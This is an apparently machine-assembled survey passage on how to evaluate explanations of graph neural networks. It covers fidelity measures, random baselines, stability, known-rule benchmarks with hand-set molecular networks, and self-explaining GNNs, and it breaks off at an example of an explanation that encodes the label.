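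One experiment compared two versions of Integrated Gradients for edges. The first recalculates degrees and attention weights as an edge fades out, and the second fades only the edge's message. The experiment tested both versions' edge rankings by removing edges in each of these two ways, using nine datasets, three architectures and 40 trained models for each combination of dataset and architecture. Each ranking's score was the area under the curve of the drop in the class score as the top 10% to 50% of edges were removed.

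In GIN, which adds up messages with fixed weights, the two kinds of removal are provably identical, and the measured scores agreed to within $10^{-5}$. For GCNs and attention networks, 11 combinations gave usable results, and in nine of them each ranking did better when the evaluator removed edges the same way the explainer had. Measuring probability instead of the class score could also change the outcome, as could treating an undirected edge as one item instead of two one-way edges.

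A new explainer can therefore beat an old one on fidelity just because its designers tested both with the kind of edge removal the new one uses. The effect was less consistent for GNNExplainer. The kind of removal changed its scores in seven of the 11 combinations, but each version beat the other under its own kind of removal in only four. Di Mauro and colleagues recommend reporting the kind of removal with every fidelity score, and testing both kinds when it isn't clear from the question which one is right.

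### How far different measures can be compared

Azzolin and colleagues show that the common measures of faithfulness are all versions of one formula. For sufficiency, it is

$$\mathrm{Suf}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_S}\big[\, d\big(f(G),\, f(G')\big) \,\big]$$

where $p_S$ determines which altered graphs $G'$ the evaluator tries, all of them containing the explanation, and $d$ measures how much the output changes. Fidelity-minus tries a single graph, the explanation alone, and compares probabilities. Robust fidelity tries many graphs with a few edges missing. Other measures set irrelevant features to zero, or record only whether the label flips. Necessity has a matching formula in which the explanation changes and the rest stays.

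For some model and some graph, changing the set of altered graphs can provably move an explanation's score across the whole range of $d$. So a score of 0.9 under one measure doesn't guarantee any particular score under another. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

Their experiment gives some idea of ordinary cases. They measured the sufficiency of explanations from three self-explaining GNNs, first by replacing the rest of each graph with the rest of another and deleting some edges, then by deletion alone. GSAT rose from 78 to 84 and overtook LECI, which went from 81 to 82. CIGA was last both times, with 65 and 73. Scores varied by up to seven points between seeds, so the change in first place may be partly noise. The changes of six and eight points for GSAT and CIGA are better evidence that the measures differ, so scores from papers that use different tests shouldn't be compared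 in the same table.

A perfect sufficiency score isn't always desirable. Azzolin and colleagues consider injective GNNs, which give different representations to different inputs. Any change within the receptive field then alters the output at least slightly, so the only strictly sufficient explanation is the entire receptive field, which is uninformative. A useful explanation of such a model has to leave out effects below some threshold, which someone has to choose.

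### Explainers against random choices

An explainer should at least do better than random choice, which can be tested without knowing the right explanation. In *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021) compared seven explainers with two random baselines, one choosing edges and the other node features, on nine real datasets. The datasets were five citation and academic networks (Cora, PubMed, Citeseer, Ogbn-mag and Ogbn-arxiv), the MUTAG molecules, and three datasets on credit and criminal justice. The explainers were gradients, Integrated Gradients, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, GraphMask, GraphLIME and PGM-Explainer. The last two fit a simpler model to the GNN's behaviour around one node.

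Agarwal and colleagues had each explanation method keep its top 25% of edges or features. They made small changes to the target node's features and edges, and measured how far the network's output from the kept parts alone differed from its output from the full input. They call the average difference unfaithfulness. Their instability score is the distance between the explanations before and after a small change. Lower is better for both scores.

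| Method | Unfaithfulness, credit default | Instability, credit default | Unfaithfulness, Ogbn-arxiv | Instability, Ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.020 | 0.376 | 0.431 | 0.378 |
| Random features | 0.098 | 0.426 | 0.529 | 0.375 |
| Gradient | 0.092 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.359 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.147 | 0.140 | 0.528 | 0.372 |
| GraphLIME | 0.038 | 0.225 | 0.260 | 0.374 |
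| PGM-Explainer | 0.283 | 0.156 | 0.413 | 0.270 |
| GraphMask | 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.586 | 0.125 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.021 | 0.375 | 0.430 | 0.376 |
| PGExplainer | 0.028 | 0.364 | 0.338 | 0.381 |

Agarwal and colleagues report that random edges had the lowest unfaithfulness on most of the datasets. On the two datasets shown here, random edges ranked second and fifth out of nine, with scores close to GNNExplainer's on both. GraphMask was the most faithful method on one dataset and the least faithful on the other.

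The result counts against the explainers, but it also casts doubt on the measure. A method that selects edges leaves all the node features in place, so if the model relies mostly on the target's own features, any quarter of the edges will preserve the output, and a random quarter will look faithful. Unfaithfulness also tests only sufficiency, meaning whether the selected edges are enough to preserve the output. A test that removed those edges instead might show that GNNExplainer does better than random selection.

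Later comparisons were broader, but none found an explainer that was best throughout. Rathee and colleagues tested nine explainers on four architectures. Longa and colleagues noted that several earlier comparisons, including Agarwal's, had used a single architecture, so it was unclear whether their rankings would hold for another. They applied twelve explainers to eight architectures trained on six datasets, chosen to show how architecture, explainer and task type each affect the explanation.

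The 2026 comparison by Nerini and colleagues extends this to regression and to predictions about edges. It again found no overall winner, although some explainers were consistently among those that no rival beat on both of two measures at once. The poor results of several popular methods against random removal orders suggest that the problem Agarwal and colleagues found five years earlier wasn't confined to their measure. (A random order would itself win about half the time in that test, or less if there are ties.)

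How well gradient methods score can depend heavily on the test. Agarwal and colleagues rated them poor on faithfulness. Amara and colleagues ranked them above GNNExplainer by ordinary fidelity but below it after further training. In Shokouhinejad and colleagues' malware study, Integrated Gradients, saliency and a variant called guided backpropagation were the three best of five explainers. A bank choosing an explainer would learn more than it would from any of these rankings by testing explainers on its own model, using the kind of removal that matches its question.

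### Stability across repeated runs

An explanation is stable if it stays nearly the same under small changes that don't change the prediction. Some papers use the word for other properties. In *Zorro*, stability means how little the prediction depends on values outside the explanation. Chen and colleagues use it for how little fidelity varies with explanation size, and Nerini and colleagues use it for agreement between repeated runs on the same input.

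Repeated runs matter for methods with a random start. A gradient gives the same answer every time, while GNNExplainer may keep a different pair of red neighbours in the voting network on each run. Nerini and colleagues scale each list of edge scores to length 1 and compute

$$\text{stability} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \hat s_1 - \hat s_2 \rVert$$

averaged over pairs of runs. They found that stability was generally high. But masks contain only positive numbers, which makes any two of them fairly similar. Two long masks filled with independent random numbers between 0 and 1 would score about 0.65, and two different pairs of red neighbours score 0.5, although they share only one node. Di Mauro and colleagues, who ran GNNExplainer five times on each graph, report that the runs often disagreed.

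### Small changes to the graph

Agarwal and colleagues' instability scores can be compared with chance. If two explanations each select a quarter of the edges at random, they disagree about an edge with probability $2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.375$. GNNExplainer's instability was 0.375 on the credit data and 0.376 on Ogbn-arxiv, so its explanations before and after a small change to the graph were about as different as two unrelated selections. Integrated Gradients, GraphLIME and PGExplainer also scored within 0.01 of 0.375 on Ogbn-arxiv. Some of GNNExplainer's instability may come from its random start rather than the change to the graph.

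Low instability doesn't guarantee a good explanation. An explainer that always returned the same edges would be perfectly stable, and GraphMask was both the most stable and the least faithful method on Ogbn-arxiv. A changed explanation isn't always a fault, either. Rathee and colleagues point out that a random edit can affect part of the explanation without changing the prediction. For example, deleting one of the three red neighbours leaves the prediction red, but a faithful explanation has to change.

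Shokouhinejad and colleagues tested a different kind of consistency in malware detection. Their graphs represent programs, with blocks of instructions as nodes and possible jumps between them as edges. A three-layer GCN classified programs as malicious or benign with 94.7% accuracy, compared with about 81% for always answering "malicious". For each graph, they made ten copies with a few random nodes removed and ten with a few random edges removed. They kept the copies for which the network's prediction stayed the same and its representation stayed similar, and recorded the gap between the highest and lowest fidelity across them.

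The gap was generally narrow for fidelity-plus and somewhat wider for fidelity-minus, and the best three explainers were reasonably consistent on both. This shows that the quality of the explanations stayed about the same, but the explanations themselves may have changed. Every pair of red neighbours in the voting network has a fidelity-plus of 0.38 and a fidelity-minus of 0, so an explainer could choose a different pair on every copy and still appear perfectly consistent. Such changes would matter to an analyst who wanted to know which block of code was malicious.

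Shokouhinejad and colleagues also merged the edge rankings of their two best explainers, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. The merged ranking preserved the model's accuracy slightly better than either ranking alone. But agreement between the two methods is weak evidence that they are right, because both use the same network's gradients and can make the same errors.

Random edits probably understate the problem, because somebody who chooses small edits deliberately can change an explanation while leaving the prediction as it was.

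### Architecture and edge direction

Explanations also change with the model. The *Zorro* paper compared four architectures on real datasets and found that they based their decisions on very different amounts of the input. This variation can be faithful, because two networks with the same accuracy may rely on different parts of the input, and a good explainer should then produce different explanations.

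Edge direction raises a similar issue. Payments go from one account to another, but many GNNs require undirected graphs, so developers often make every edge run both ways before training. Sun, Li and Dong measured the effect by training GCNs with and without edge directions on artificial graphs in which direction matters. They compared the explanations with the planted answer using the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a planted edge scores higher than another edge.

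| Dataset | GNNExplainer, direction dropped | GNNExplainer, direction kept | PGExplainer, direction dropped | PGExplainer, direction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLink-Motif (directed) | 0.793 | 0.914 | 0.778 | 0.905 |
| DiLink-Base (directed) | 0.777 | 0.905 | 0.769 | 0.895 |
| BA-Shapes (undirected) | 0.925 | 0.926 | 0.963 | 0.962 |
| Tree-Cycles (undirected) | 0.948 | 0.937 | 0.987 | 0.987 |

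Keeping the edge directions raised the AUC by about 0.13 where they mattered and changed little elsewhere. Sun, Li and Dong conclude that dropping the directions makes explanations misleading. But they trained a separate model for each setting, and a model trained without the directions can't have used them. Its explanation may have been faithful to a worse model. An investigator tracing payments still has reason to keep the directions, because an explanation made without them won't recover the route of the money.

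### Explanations that come with a confidence score

If explanations vary this much, users need to know which ones to rely on. In *Is Your Explanation Reliable* (2025), Zhang, Liu and colleagues proposed confidence-aware explanation, in which the explainer also scores the reliability of its explanation. This score would be most useful for unfamiliar graphs, where both the model and the explainer are most likely to fail.

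Confidence scores need testing too. The most direct test is whether high-confidence explanations are right more often than low-confidence ones, which requires tasks where the correct explanation is known. Agreement across repeated runs isn't enough, because an explainer can make the same mistake every time, and neither is high fidelity, for the reasons above.

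## Testing explanations on models whose decision rule is known

Suppose a model labels a molecule mutagenic, and an explainer highlights a chain of carbon atoms instead of the nitro group a chemist would expect. The explainer may have failed, or it may have correctly identified a shortcut that the model learned because long carbon chains happened to be common among the mutagenic molecules in its training data. The explanation looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing the model's rule without relying on an explainer. Researchers first tried to control the rule through the training data, and more recently by setting the model's weights directly.

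### Why planted motifs don't settle it

Most early tests planted a motif in artificial graphs, trained a GNN to detect it and treated the motif as the correct explanation. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer criticised this practice in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, restate three of the pitfalls. The graph may contain redundant evidence, so a model can reach the right label using a pattern other than the planted one. The model may be a weak predictor that never learned the planted pattern. Some planted explanations are so easy to find that a randomly chosen node or edge scores well.

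A model may not need the whole house motif to label a node in BA-Shapes. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) trained a three-layer GCN on this dataset to label each node as the top, shoulder or bottom of a house, or as outside any house. For shoulder nodes, they then showed the model only parts of the house. The roof triangle alone and the square alone each nearly always gave the correct label, with about the same certainty as the whole house. An explainer that returned only the triangle might therefore be right, but a comparison with the whole house would count three of the six edges as missing.

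Himmelhuber and colleagues suggest searching for the motif that makes the model most certain and treating it as the correct explanation. This adapts the correct explanation to the model, but the search is nearly the same as GNNExplainer's, so it would favour GNNExplainer. It also depends on the model's output for isolated fragments, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

They also found a problem with the usual score, AUC. For shoulder nodes, GNNExplainer had an AUC of 0.98, but the area under its precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the top-ranked edges are correct, was only 0.51. The two scores can differ this much because a motif has few edges. If the 12 top-ranked edges out of 600 are all wrong and the six motif edges come next, the AUC is still 0.98.

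GraphXAI, a software library by Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, includes a generator of artificial graphs designed to avoid the three pitfalls. The library also allows for several correct answers and scores an explainer against whichever one it matches best. In the mutagenicity data, for example, a carbon ring with either an NH₂ or an NO₂ group counts as a valid explanation. None of the eight explainers tested did well on every measure, though SubgraphX did best on average on the artificial graphs. Unfaithfulness was about 60% lower when the planted motif was a triangle than when it was a house. Part of that gap may arise because the test kept only the top 25% of each explanation, and a larger motif may not fit.

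GraphXAI improved the data, but it still trained the models, and no dataset can guarantee which rule a trained model learns.

### Known rules on real molecules

Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, tested explanations on 50,000 real molecules, using seven tasks with exact rules. Three tasks are to detect boron, phosphorus and any halogen, respectively. Two involve larger structures, with one task to detect indole (a pair of fused rings with one nitrogen) and the other to detect any of 480 patterns known to interfere with drug-screening tests. The last two are to predict whether the molecule has more than four rings and whether any ring has more than six atoms.

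B-XAIC differs from earlier benchmarks mainly in scoring explanations of molecules that lack the pattern, where no atom should stand out, and in checking what the trained model relied on. An explainer passes the test on a molecule without the pattern if none of its scores is a statistical outlier, meaning that none lies beyond the middle half of the scores by more than 1.5 times that half's spread. To check the model, Proszewska and colleagues changed the marked atoms to carbon and measured the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections. It fell from 99.8% to 0 for boron, from 99.3% to 8.6% for indole, and from 94.0% to 39.6% for the interference patterns. The model also recognised the single atoms and indole almost perfectly in random combinations of atoms that could not be synthesised.

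These checks make a shortcut less likely but can't exclude one. Indole has eight carbon atoms and one nitrogen, so changing its atoms to carbon changes only the nitrogen. The test therefore shows that the model depends on the nitrogen, but it doesn't show that the model uses both rings. For the interference patterns, the remaining 39.6% suggests that the model partly relies on something else.

With the most accurate architecture, a GIN, gradient methods were best at ranking the marked atoms above the others, with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.87. But four of the five gradient methods highlighted something in roughly half or more of the molecules that lacked the pattern. Integrated Gradients correctly highlighted nothing in only 39% of these molecules, compared with 98% for PGM-Explainer and 94% for SubgraphX, which had AUCs of 0.76 and 0.74. GNNExplainer was mediocre at both tasks, with an AUC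 of 0.67 and nothing highlighted in 68% of the molecules without the pattern.

The pass rates are harder to interpret than the AUCs. An explanation that gives a third of the atoms a score of 1 and the rest 0 passes, because scores of 0 and 1 both fall within the middle half. A model that detects indole may also respond weakly to half an indole, and a faithful explanation should then be uneven. Proszewska and colleagues acknowledge that a low score on a trained model may be due to either the explainer or the model.

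### Building the model by hand

A researcher who chooses every weight in a model knows its decision rule. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021) took this approach outside graphs, using generated formulas whose feature contributions a program could extract exactly. Monti et al. (2024), in *A True-to-the-Model Axiomatic Benchmark for Graph-Based Explainers*, applied it to GNNs. They distinguish explanations that are true to the model from those true to the data. They built three kinds of node classifier with known logic and proved that the features able to change a prediction were exactly the ones they had marked as important. Small technical details often affected the explainers they tested in counter-intuitive ways.

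Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson (2025), in *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers*, did the same for edges. Their model is similar to the voting network. Nodes start with one of two labels or none, and each node takes the label of the majority of its labelled neighbours. A second layer repeats the vote after scaling every node's message to the same length, so a neighbour whose label won by a large majority counts the same as one whose label won by a single vote.

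A set of edges counts as important if removing all of it lowers the predicted class's probability to 0.5 or less and removing only part of it does not. An edge is relevant if it belongs to any such set. In the one-layer voting network, any two red edges form an important set, so all three red edges are relevant and the blue and grey ones are not. This definition accounts for redundancy, because an explainer gets no credit for picking two red edges and dropping the third.

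The explainers did well on this model. On the citation network Cora, GNNExplainer, Integrated Gradients and LRP all had average areas under the precision-recall curve above 0.99. On the larger and denser Ogbn-arxiv, LRP scored 0.975, GNNExplainer 0.953, Integrated Gradients 0.921 and Deconvolution, another gradient method, 0.657.

Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson traced the errors to two causes. One was that explainers marked edges as important when they led into a neighbour that had voted the other way. A red vote that loses at a blue neighbour never reaches the target, so the edge that carried it is irrelevant. The researchers corrected this by treating all edges into a neighbour as unimportant whenever the edge from that neighbour to the target is unimportant. The correction raised Deconvolution's score on Ogbn-arxiv to 0.962.

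The other cause was that many scores from LRP and Deconvolution shrank almost to zero in dense graphs. Multiplying the model's weights by a factor below 1 largely fixed this without changing any predicted class. A likely reason is that a large majority pushes the input of the final sigmoid into the range where the curve is almost flat, and smaller weights bring it back out.

### Fourteen hand-set networks for real molecules

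The voting models follow known but simple rules. B-XAIC uses realistic molecules, but its models are trained rather than built to follow a known rule. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) combine known rules with real molecules in *WOMBAT*. They set the weights of 14 GNNs by hand so that each detects one chemical motif. The motifs range from an aldehyde group (a carbon with one hydrogen and a double bond to oxygen) to long chains that take seven layers to detect.

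Each atom's features record its element and its number of hydrogens, and each bond's features record its type. The message from atom $u$ to atom $v$ is a product of three factors:

$$m_{u \to v} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_u^\top W_{\mathrm{from}}) \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_v^\top W_{\mathrm{to}}) \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(e_{uv}^\top W_e)$$

If the sender, the receiver or the bond is of the wrong kind, its factor is zero and so is the message. Each atom then adds up its messages and a constant $b$:

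$$z_v = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b + \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} m_{u \to v}\Big)$$

The constant lets the network count neighbours. To check that a nitrogen has four carbon neighbours, the network adds a message of 1 from each carbon and subtracts 3, so the result is positive only if there are at least four.

The aldehyde network needs just one layer. One entry of the carbon's representation becomes positive if the carbon has one hydrogen and a double bond to oxygen, and another if it has one hydrogen and a single bond to any other atom. The readout then looks for an atom where both entries are positive. Matuszek and colleagues built every network with two alternative readouts:

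$$r_1 = \max_{v} \prod_k \mathrm{ReLU}(z_{v,k}), \qquad r_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1 - \prod_v \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \textstyle\prod_k \mathrm{ReLU}(z_{v,k})\big)\Big)$$

In both readouts, the product over $k$ requires all of an atom's entries to be positive, and the outer operation requires at least one such atom. The first has no upper limit, while the second never exceeds 1.

The messages are products, so an atom whose features are all zero can neither send nor receive anything. Zeroing an atom is therefore the same as deleting it, so the meaning of "removed" is clear and zero is a suitable baseline for Integrated Gradients. Matuszek and colleagues prove that, with the second readout, the marked atoms get the best possible score on both fidelity tests.

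They validated each network on molecules from PubChem, a public chemical database, including more than five million without the network's motif. Some of these were "hard" molecules, which share at least half of the motif's local features. None of the networks made an error. There is less evidence about missed motifs for two of the networks, because only 24 molecules contained one motif and 34 contained the other.

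A few of the rules also relax the original chemical definitions, which sometimes require neighbouring atoms to be distinct in ways that message passing can't check. For one motif, the original and relaxed rules gave different results on 74% of the molecules compared, either for whether the motif was present or for which atoms belonged to it. These differences don't affect the test of the explainers, because the marked atoms follow the rule that the network implements.

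### How seven explainers did

Matuszek and colleagues tested seven explainers on up to 10,000 molecules with each motif and 10,000 without it. They ran the two slowest, Shapley value sampling and SubgraphX, on at most 100 of each. Average precision, like the precision-recall area, is higher when the top-ranked atoms are correct. The table shows averages over the 14 networks.

| Explainer | AUC, $r_1$ | AUC, $r_2$ | Average precision, $r_1$ | Average precision, $r_2$ |
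|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.962 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.816 | 0.812 |
| Saliency | 0.972 | 0.500 | 0.963 | 0.343 |
| Input times gradient | 0.971 | 0.500 | 0.962 | 0.343 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 | 0.402 | 0.404 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.404 | 0.404 |
| Same score for every atom | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.343 | 0.343 |

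The averages for GNNExplainer and PGExplainer combine near-perfect results on the aldehyde network with an AUC of exactly 0.500 on each of the other 13 networks. Integrated Gradients with the second readout ranked all motif atoms above all other atoms in every molecule for 11 of the 14 networks.

On molecules without the motif, every explanation passed B-XAIC's outlier test except one of PGExplainer's 140,000. An explainer that gives every atom the same score passes this test automatically, so the high pass rate is weak evidence that the explanations are good.

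### What went wrong with gradients and sampling

When only one atom matches, the second readout reduces to $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a)$, where $a$ is the product of that atom's entries. This flat function motivated Integrated Gradients. In any molecule that contains the motif, the output is 1 and the slope is zero, so saliency and input times gradient give every atom the same score.

The first readout has no flat part, but its maximum sends the whole gradient to one atom, so if a molecule contains the motif twice, only one copy gets credit. Under this readout, gradient methods have their lowest AUC, 0.870, for a carbon with one hydrogen and three other neighbours, a motif that can easily occur several times in a molecule.

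Shapley value sampling failed to rank atoms perfectly mainly because it used too few samples. For the largest motif, it ranked all the atoms correctly in only 3 of 22 molecules, and more samples improved the results. SubgraphX returns a set of atoms instead of graded scores, so each atom it wrongly includes or omits lowers its measured performance more.

Integrated Gradients made most of its errors on the network for Pattern 4, an ester linked by two carbons to a nitrogen with two ethyl groups. It failed to rank the atoms perfectly in 173 of 1,137 molecules, or about 15%. In one of these, a methyl group attached to the nitrogen scored higher than two atoms of the motif, although the methyl group is outside the motif and removing it doesn't change the prediction.

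The cause lies in how the network counts the nitrogen's neighbours. The motif accounts for three carbons, but a positively charged nitrogen can have a fourth. Matuszek and colleagues therefore built one circuit for nitrogens with three carbon neighbours and another for those with four. When Integrated Gradients scales every atom and bond by $\alpha$, each first-layer message becomes $\alpha^3$, and the signal for four carbons is

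$$\mathrm{ReLU}(4\alpha^3 - 3)$$

This is positive only when $\alpha$ is above about 0.91. Above that value, a slightly stronger methyl group strengthens the signal, which passes through three more layers to the output. The methyl group's gradient spikes near $\alpha = 0.98$, and Integrated Gradients adds this spike to the group's score. With the rest of the molecule at full strength, a partly present methyl group can turn off the prediction, because it blocks the three-carbon circuit without fully activating the other circuit. No real molecule has a partial methyl group, so this is an effect of the path.

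Matuszek and colleagues classify the methyl group's score as unfaithful. They are right if an explanation should describe the model's rule, since the prediction doesn't need the methyl group. But when the methyl group is present, the four-carbon circuit counts it, and the three-carbon circuit would replace that circuit only if the methyl group were removed. An engineer who wanted to know which atoms took part in the calculation could reasonably want the methyl group included.

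In the Pattern 5 network, Integrated Gradients failed on 2 of 31 molecules. In one, a carbon outside the motif scored higher than an NH₂ group inside it. The carbon makes some internal signals stronger than the prediction requires, which has no effect on the prediction for the whole molecule. But near the end of the method's path, where every atom is slightly weakened, the extra strength raises the output.

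### Why PGExplainer cannot tell many edges apart

PGExplainer can't distinguish between edges whose endpoints have identical final representations. In the hand-set networks, this affects many edges, because only the atom where the last condition is met needs a positive signal, and most other atoms end with representations of all zeros. An edge inside the motif therefore often gets the same score as one outside it, however well PGExplainer is trained.

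This limits PGExplainer most on large motifs, but it also failed on small ones that it could in principle have identified. Matuszek and colleagues ran it seven times with the best training settings they had found, and it identified the chloromethyl group (a carbon bonded to two hydrogens and a chlorine) in only one run. PGExplainer therefore has at least two separate problems, the limited information it receives and its unreliable training.

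The aldehyde network requires the carbon to have both a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to another atom, but PGExplainer learned to check only for the double bond. A carbon with one hydrogen and a double bond to oxygen almost always has the single bond too. PGExplainer therefore also highlights formyl anions, rare fragments that have the double bond but not the single bond, which explains its one failure on molecules without the motif.

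### Why GNNExplainer stays near chance

He and Mishne showed that in simple networks GNNExplainer's mask follows the signs of the edge gradients. GNNExplainer also did well on the voting model of Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson, so its failure on 13 of the 14 hand-set networks needs explaining. Matuszek and colleagues mention its sensitivity to settings, but none of the 50,000 random combinations they tried on a single molecule with a chloromethyl group worked. Replacing the products in the network with minimums, to make the network's decisions less abrupt, didn't help either.

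The mask's starting values are a more likely cause. GNNExplainer starts the mask weights near 0.5. When the atoms at both ends of a bond have weight 0.5, the message between them is at most $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. A network that requires two neighbours adds two such messages and subtracts 1, which gives at most $-0.5$, and the ReLU turns this into zero. The output stays at zero under small changes to the mask, so the prediction contributes no gradient. Only the penalties still change the mask, and they don't depend on where the motif is.

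The aldehyde network fits this account. It is the only one of the 14 whose motif can be detected without counting two or more bonds of the same type at one atom, so a weakened signal still reaches its output. With the second readout, GNNExplainer had a perfect AUC on this network, while saliency and input times gradient were at chance. With the first readout, GNNExplainer scored 0.980, the same as all three gradient methods. On the other networks, the first readout gives useful gradients at the intact molecule, but GNNExplainer still fails, which suggests that its performance depends on the gradient at the half-strength mask.

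The minimum-based version has the same problem, because two messages at half strength add up to at most 1, and subtracting 1 leaves at most 0.

This doesn't contradict He and Mishne's result, which applies only when the output's slope keeps the same sign as an edge's weight goes from 1 to 0. In the voting model, weakening an edge changes the vote gradually, so the slope at the intact graph is a good guide to the slope at half strength. In the hand-set networks, the slope is zero over most of the range. Integrated Gradients succeeds because its path crosses the narrow stretch where the output changes. Starting GNNExplainer's mask close to 1 and using the first readout would directly test this explanation.

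### Same predictions, different explanations

Many networks can detect the same motif. Matuszek and colleagues built three more for the aldehyde group and checked each on a million molecules. One has six layers. The first identifies the relevant carbon and oxygen atoms, the next four only pass these signals on, and the last checks for the double bond. To pass a signal on, an atom needs a message from at least one neighbour, which every bonded atom has. These four layers therefore never change the prediction for a real molecule.

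On the original one-layer network, Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 molecules tested. On the six-layer version, it did so in only 7.6%, although its average AUC was still 0.97. Integrated Gradients evaluates the network at fractional feature values, where the strength of each passed-on signal depends on the neighbours' features, so atoms outside the motif receive part of the attribution.

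This is consistent with implementation invariance, the axiom that networks computing the same function should get the same scores. The two networks agree on every real molecule but differ on the fractional molecules between the baseline and the input, which Integrated Gradients also uses. But a chemist couldn't tell from the networks' predictions on real molecules which one would give the cleaner explanation.

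The other two networks have a similar effect on PGExplainer. One leaves a positive signal only on the aldehyde carbon, and PGExplainer's explanations of it were always perfect. The other moves that signal to the carbon's neighbours, so edges leading away from the motif look the same as edges inside it, and PGExplainer's explanations were perfect for only 5% of molecules. An explainer's good result on one network is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another, even if both follow the same rule.

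### From hand-set to trained networks

Matuszek and colleagues warn against using WOMBAT to rank explainers. The benchmark can show that a failure is possible and why it happens, but not how common it is in trained GNNs. Trained networks rarely have thresholds as sharp as those of the hand-set networks, or as many representations of exactly zero, so GNNExplainer and PGExplainer may do better on them. Integrated Gradients could do worse, because redundant messages interfere with it and the hand-set networks block most of these. The motifs also leave out all rings, which standard message passing can't reliably detect, so the benchmark has no equivalent of B-XAIC's indole task. A perfect AUC shows only that some cut-off separates the motif from the rest of the graph, and a user who doesn't know the motif still has to choose that cut-off.

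To see how much the results depend on the architecture, they also set the weights of a network that uses GINEConv, a standard layer, by hand. This network detects molecules that contain both a fluorine atom bonded to another atom and a carbon with a double bond to oxygen. The explainers did much worse on it. Saliency had the highest average AUC, 0.788, and GNNExplainer, Integrated Gradients and input times gradient all scored about 0.708. Only saliency ranked any molecule's atoms perfectly, and it did so for 3 of the 9,999 molecules.

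Much of this comes from the difference between an atom's features and its presence. The network represents oxygen as a list of zeros, so Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline can't assign it any importance, although the prediction depends on an oxygen being there. Similarly, the atom bonded to fluorine only has to be present to receive fluorine's message. Integrated Gradients, input times gradient and Shapley value sampling missed both atoms. Saliency also missed fluorine's neighbour but highlighted the oxygen, apparently by accident, because it includes gradients for elements other than the atom's own. Matuszek and colleagues suggest that masking the graph's edges instead of its features might reveal fluorine's neighbour.

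Most explainers also failed the outlier test on molecules that should get a negative prediction, with Integrated Gradients passing on only 15%. But many of these molecules contain one of the two required groups, which raises the network's output, so uneven scores can be faithful. Some of the explanations that B-XAIC counts as failures on molecules without the pattern may also be faithful for this reason.

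## Models that produce their own explanations

A self-explaining GNN selects a subgraph and predicts from it, so each prediction comes with its own explanation. Such a model can classify every graph correctly while its explanations show only nodes irrelevant to the answer. Even so, people generally consider these explanations more trustworthy than post-hoc ones, according to *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

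### An extractor and a classifier

The model has two parts, which developers train together. The extractor $e$ reads the whole graph and gives every node or edge a score between 0 and 1. A cut-off, or a rule that keeps a fixed number of top scores, turns the scores into a subgraph $R = e(G)$. The classifier $g$ then makes the prediction:

$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

Without some pressure to be selective, the extractor could simply pass on the whole graph. SMGNN, one of these models, adds size and entropy penalties much like GNNExplainer's to the usual classification loss:

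$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{clf}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|V|} \sum_{u} p_u + \frac{\lambda_2}{|V|} \sum_{u} H(p_u)$$

Here $p_u$ is the score of node $u$ and $|V|$ is the number of nodes. Another model, GSAT, pulls every score towards a fixed value $r$ instead:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{clf}} + \lambda \sum_u \left[ p_u \log \frac{p_u}{r} + (1 - p_u) \log \frac{1 - p_u}{1 - r} \right]$$

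A node with a score of $r$ incurs no penalty, and raising its score to 1 adds a penalty of $\lambda \log(1/r)$. A third model, DIR, has no size penalty and always keeps a fixed share of the graph.

### Why the explanations seem bound to be faithful

The case for trusting these models is a short argument:

1. The classifier sees only the selected subgraph.
2. The classifier alone determines the prediction.
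3. So everything that affected the prediction is in the subgraph.

In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) examined whether these models fulfil their implicit guarantee of faithful explanations, and found limitations in both the models and the measures of faithfulness.

The prediction depends on the extractor as well as the classifier. The extractor processes the whole graph before choosing a subgraph, and that choice can itself encode the label. In that case, examining the subgraph does not reveal the evidence that led to the prediction.

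The premise that the classifier receives only the subgraph is also doubtful when scores can lie between 0 and 1. In most of the GSAT experiments described below, $r$ was 0.7, so the classifier still received a supposedly unimportant node's representation at 70% of its strength.

### A green node that stands for "more red"

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, illustrate the problem with a task much like the voting network's. Each graph contains red and blue nodes joined at random, and its label is positive if blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, neither of which has any edges. The following model gets every graph right:

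$$e(G) = \begin{cases} \text{green node} & \text{if red} \ge \text{blue} \\ \text{violet node} & \text{if blue} > \text{red} \end{cases} \qquad g(R) = \begin{cases} \text{negative} & \text{if } R \text{ is the green node} \\ \text{positive} & \text{if } R \text{ is the violet node} \end{cases}$$

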